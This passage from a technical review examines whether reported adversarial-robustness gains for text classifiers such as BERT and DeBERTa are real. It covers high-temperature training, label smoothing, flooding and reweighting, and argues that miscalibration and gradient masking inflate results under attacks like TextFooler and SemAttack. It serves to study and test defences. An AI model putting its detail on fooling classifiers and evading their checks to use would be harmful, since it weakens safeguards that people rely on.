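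An attacker could instead build adversarial examples on the ordinary model and submit them to the DDi model. With TextFooler, this was only slightly more effective than a direct attack, lowering DDi's accuracy from 56.5% to 52.5%, compared with 18.4% after calibration. TextFooler's texts lie just beyond the attacked model's decision boundary, so a separately trained model may still classify them correctly. A rescaled copy of the DDi model has the same boundary as the original, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original. With BAE, transferred texts were less effective than a direct attack, leaving DDi with 48.9% accuracy instead of 39.2%.

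DDi can make a classifier more robust with other settings, but a developer who tested them without calibration would reject them. When the researchers increased the PGD steps from three to seven, accuracy under PWWS attack fell from 61.1% to 40.1% before calibration but rose from 23.1% to 31.2% after it. The ordinary model scored 20.4%. The uncalibrated results varied widely between runs, but of the five settings tested, the one with the highest uncalibrated score had the lowest calibrated score.

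### Training at a high temperature

Raina, Tan and colleagues also used temperature to produce a robustness gain that remained after calibration. They divided the logits by a large number during training but not afterwards. On Rotten Tomatoes, training at a temperature of 200 raised calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Accuracy also rose from 32.4% to 35.8% under BAE, from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Both models used normalised gradients, which limited the loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures.

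Without calibration, the same model scored 56.6% under TextFooler, so most of its apparent gain was false. At a temperature of 10, a two-class model needs a logit gap of about 29 to give the correct class a probability of 95%. Once the developer removes the temperature, the same gap gives a probability that rounds to 100%.

The calibrated gain was not consistent across datasets. On AG News, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% with only 10,000 training texts. On MRPC, accuracy rose five points at a temperature of 10 and fell seven points at a temperature of 50. The Rotten Tomatoes result is also the best from five raised temperatures, and its standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points.

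The reason for the gain is unclear, and the researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work. They suggest that high temperatures make the model push the logits of different classes further apart, so that an attacker has to change them more. But sharpening also pushes the logits apart without improving robustness. A wider gap helps only if it grows more than the effect of a word replacement on the logits, and the researchers did not measure whether it does.

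High-temperature training produced the largest gains in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, but they don't describe any calibration before the attacks. The two papers used the same film-review dataset and three model families, so their results can be roughly compared at a training temperature of 10.

| Accuracy under TextFooler, without and with high-temperature training (%) | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
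|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, no calibration described | 3.9 → 35.3 | 6.8 → 42.4 | 9.9 → 47.8 |
| Raina, Tan and colleagues, calibrated | 21.0 → 25.9 | 17.0 → 22.0 | 18.8 → 23.2 |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in one paper and four to five in the other. The training set-ups differed, but calibration is the most likely explanation for the gap, given the earlier experiments. Wang and Lin cite the work on false robustness and attribute their gains to better calibration during training. However, removing the temperature at test time would make the models more confident.

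They also proposed a version that adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty about each text, using $T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. This range is so small that the extra gains of up to four points over a fixed temperature could be random variation between runs.

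The same problem appeared in recent work on images. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at high temperatures and attacked them at a temperature of 1. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at a temperature of 100 without adversarial examples had 94% accuracy under PGD and 37% under C&W, compared with 0% and 19% for ordinary training. Accuracy under PGD jumped from 0.6% at a training temperature of 10 to 91% at 30, which looks more like a numerical limit than a gradual improvement. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong class.

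### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which Zheng and colleagues applied to selected texts, also changes a classifier's confidence. Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022) applied it to all texts in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, using a milder smoothing parameter of 0.45. This gives the correct class a target probability of 77.5% with two classes and 66% with four.

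The table gives attack success rates against BERT. SemAttack, like GBDA, uses the network's gradients.

| Attack success rate, without and with smoothing (%) | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 96.4 → 88.9 | 88.3 → 77.5 | 99.3 → 92.9 |
| SemAttack | 86.4 → 54.1 | 52.7 → 30.5 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| GBDA | 98.4 → 82.9 | 98.6 → 68.9 | 99.9 → 87.0 |

On MR, smoothing barely changed TextFooler's success rate, which was 92.5% without smoothing and 92.0% with it. Clean accuracy hardly changed on any dataset.

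The Yelp results suggest that gradient masking accounts for part of the improvement. After smoothing, SemAttack, which uses the classifier's gradients, fooled it on 36% of texts, while TextFooler, which has no access to the gradients, fooled it on 93%. The two attacks choose from different replacement words, so they may succeed on different texts, but their success rates were within six points of each other before smoothing. Smoothing therefore seems to have disrupted the gradient-based search much more than it removed adversarial examples.

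Yang, Roth and colleagues also found that smoothed models were less confident when an attack fooled them. On SST-2, average confidence in these wrong answers fell from 78% to 64%. Lower confidence is useful if a person reviews uncertain cases, but it is not evidence of robustness, because smoothing lowers confidence in general. Better evidence is that TextFooler had to change the texts slightly more, as average similarity to the original fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The researchers did not recalibrate the models before attacking them.

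For two-class tasks, a moderate drop in confidence alone cannot disrupt TextFooler's search, because the candidates stay in the same order. The seven-point improvement on SST-2 may therefore be real, or smoothing may have distorted the probabilities for some texts more than others, which a single temperature could not correct.

### Could confidence explain the flooding and reweighting gains?

Raina, Tan and colleagues did not test flooding, WETAR or DSRM, and no calibrated test of these defences appears to have been published by December 2026. However, one of their experiments in effect reweighted clean examples. They divided each batch's gradient $g$ by its length, which is equivalent to multiplying every loss in the batch by $1/\|g\|$. A batch's weight therefore grows as the classifier learns it and its gradient shrinks. Applied to ordinary training on clean texts, this raised accuracy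 under TextFooler by 29 points, but calibration removed all but one point of the gain.

This shows that weights on clean texts can produce a large false gain, but this weighting rule is nearly the opposite of those in the published defences. WETAR gives little weight to texts that the classifier has already learned, and flooding reverses the update once the loss is low. WETAR might still increase confidence, because it rescales the weights in each batch to add up to one. A few uncertain texts can therefore cause a large update even when the classifier has learned the rest. Ordinary training would make a smaller update, because it would average their gradients with many near-zero ones.

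Flooding should normally reduce confidence, but it controls only the average loss. With a batch of 32 texts and a flood level of 0.10, the classifier can reach that level by giving every correct class a probability of 90%, or by giving five correct classes 53% and the other 27 almost 100%. It classifies all 32 texts correctly in both cases, but in the second an attacker could get no useful signal from most of them. An upward step would do little to correct this, because texts with probabilities near 100% have almost no gradient. Liu and colleagues did not report how confidence varied between texts, so their results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

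If flooding lowers confidence fairly evenly, the lower confidence is unlikely to explain Flooding-X's 24-point gain on SST-2. Even extreme underconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy by only three points on Rotten Tomatoes, a very similar two-class task.

On AG News, by contrast, extreme underconfidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%, and extreme overconfidence raised it to 84.8%. WETAR, Flooding-X, DSRM and Zheng and colleagues' method all scored below 84.8% on AG News with BERT, even though overconfidence left DeBERTa's answers unchanged.

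With more than two classes, temperature can change the order of the candidates even without rounding. At a very high temperature and with $K$ classes, the probability of the correct class is approximately

$$p_y \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_y - \bar{z}}{KT}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The attacker then favours replacements that lower the correct logit relative to the average of all classes instead of the strongest rival, much as PGD did against GAIRAT. This may explain part of the AG News result, but not all of it follows from the number of classes. On a set of tweets with six emotion labels, extreme underconfidence raised accuracy by only one point.

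The gains on AG News are therefore the most suspect, including WETAR's 35 points and the 65 points that Zheng and colleagues achieved with label smoothing. A calibrated attack on the finished classifiers would be an easy check because it requires no retraining. If accuracy fell to the level of undefended BERT, extreme confidence would explain the gains.

A classifier could pass this test and still hide its weaknesses in other ways. Temperature scaling rescales every text's logits by the same factor, so it cannot correct a classifier that is underconfident about obvious texts and overconfident about difficult ones, a pattern that Zheng and colleagues' training encourages. On SST-2, calibration would change TextFooler's search only if rounding had hidden differences between candidates, so a label-only attack would be more informative.
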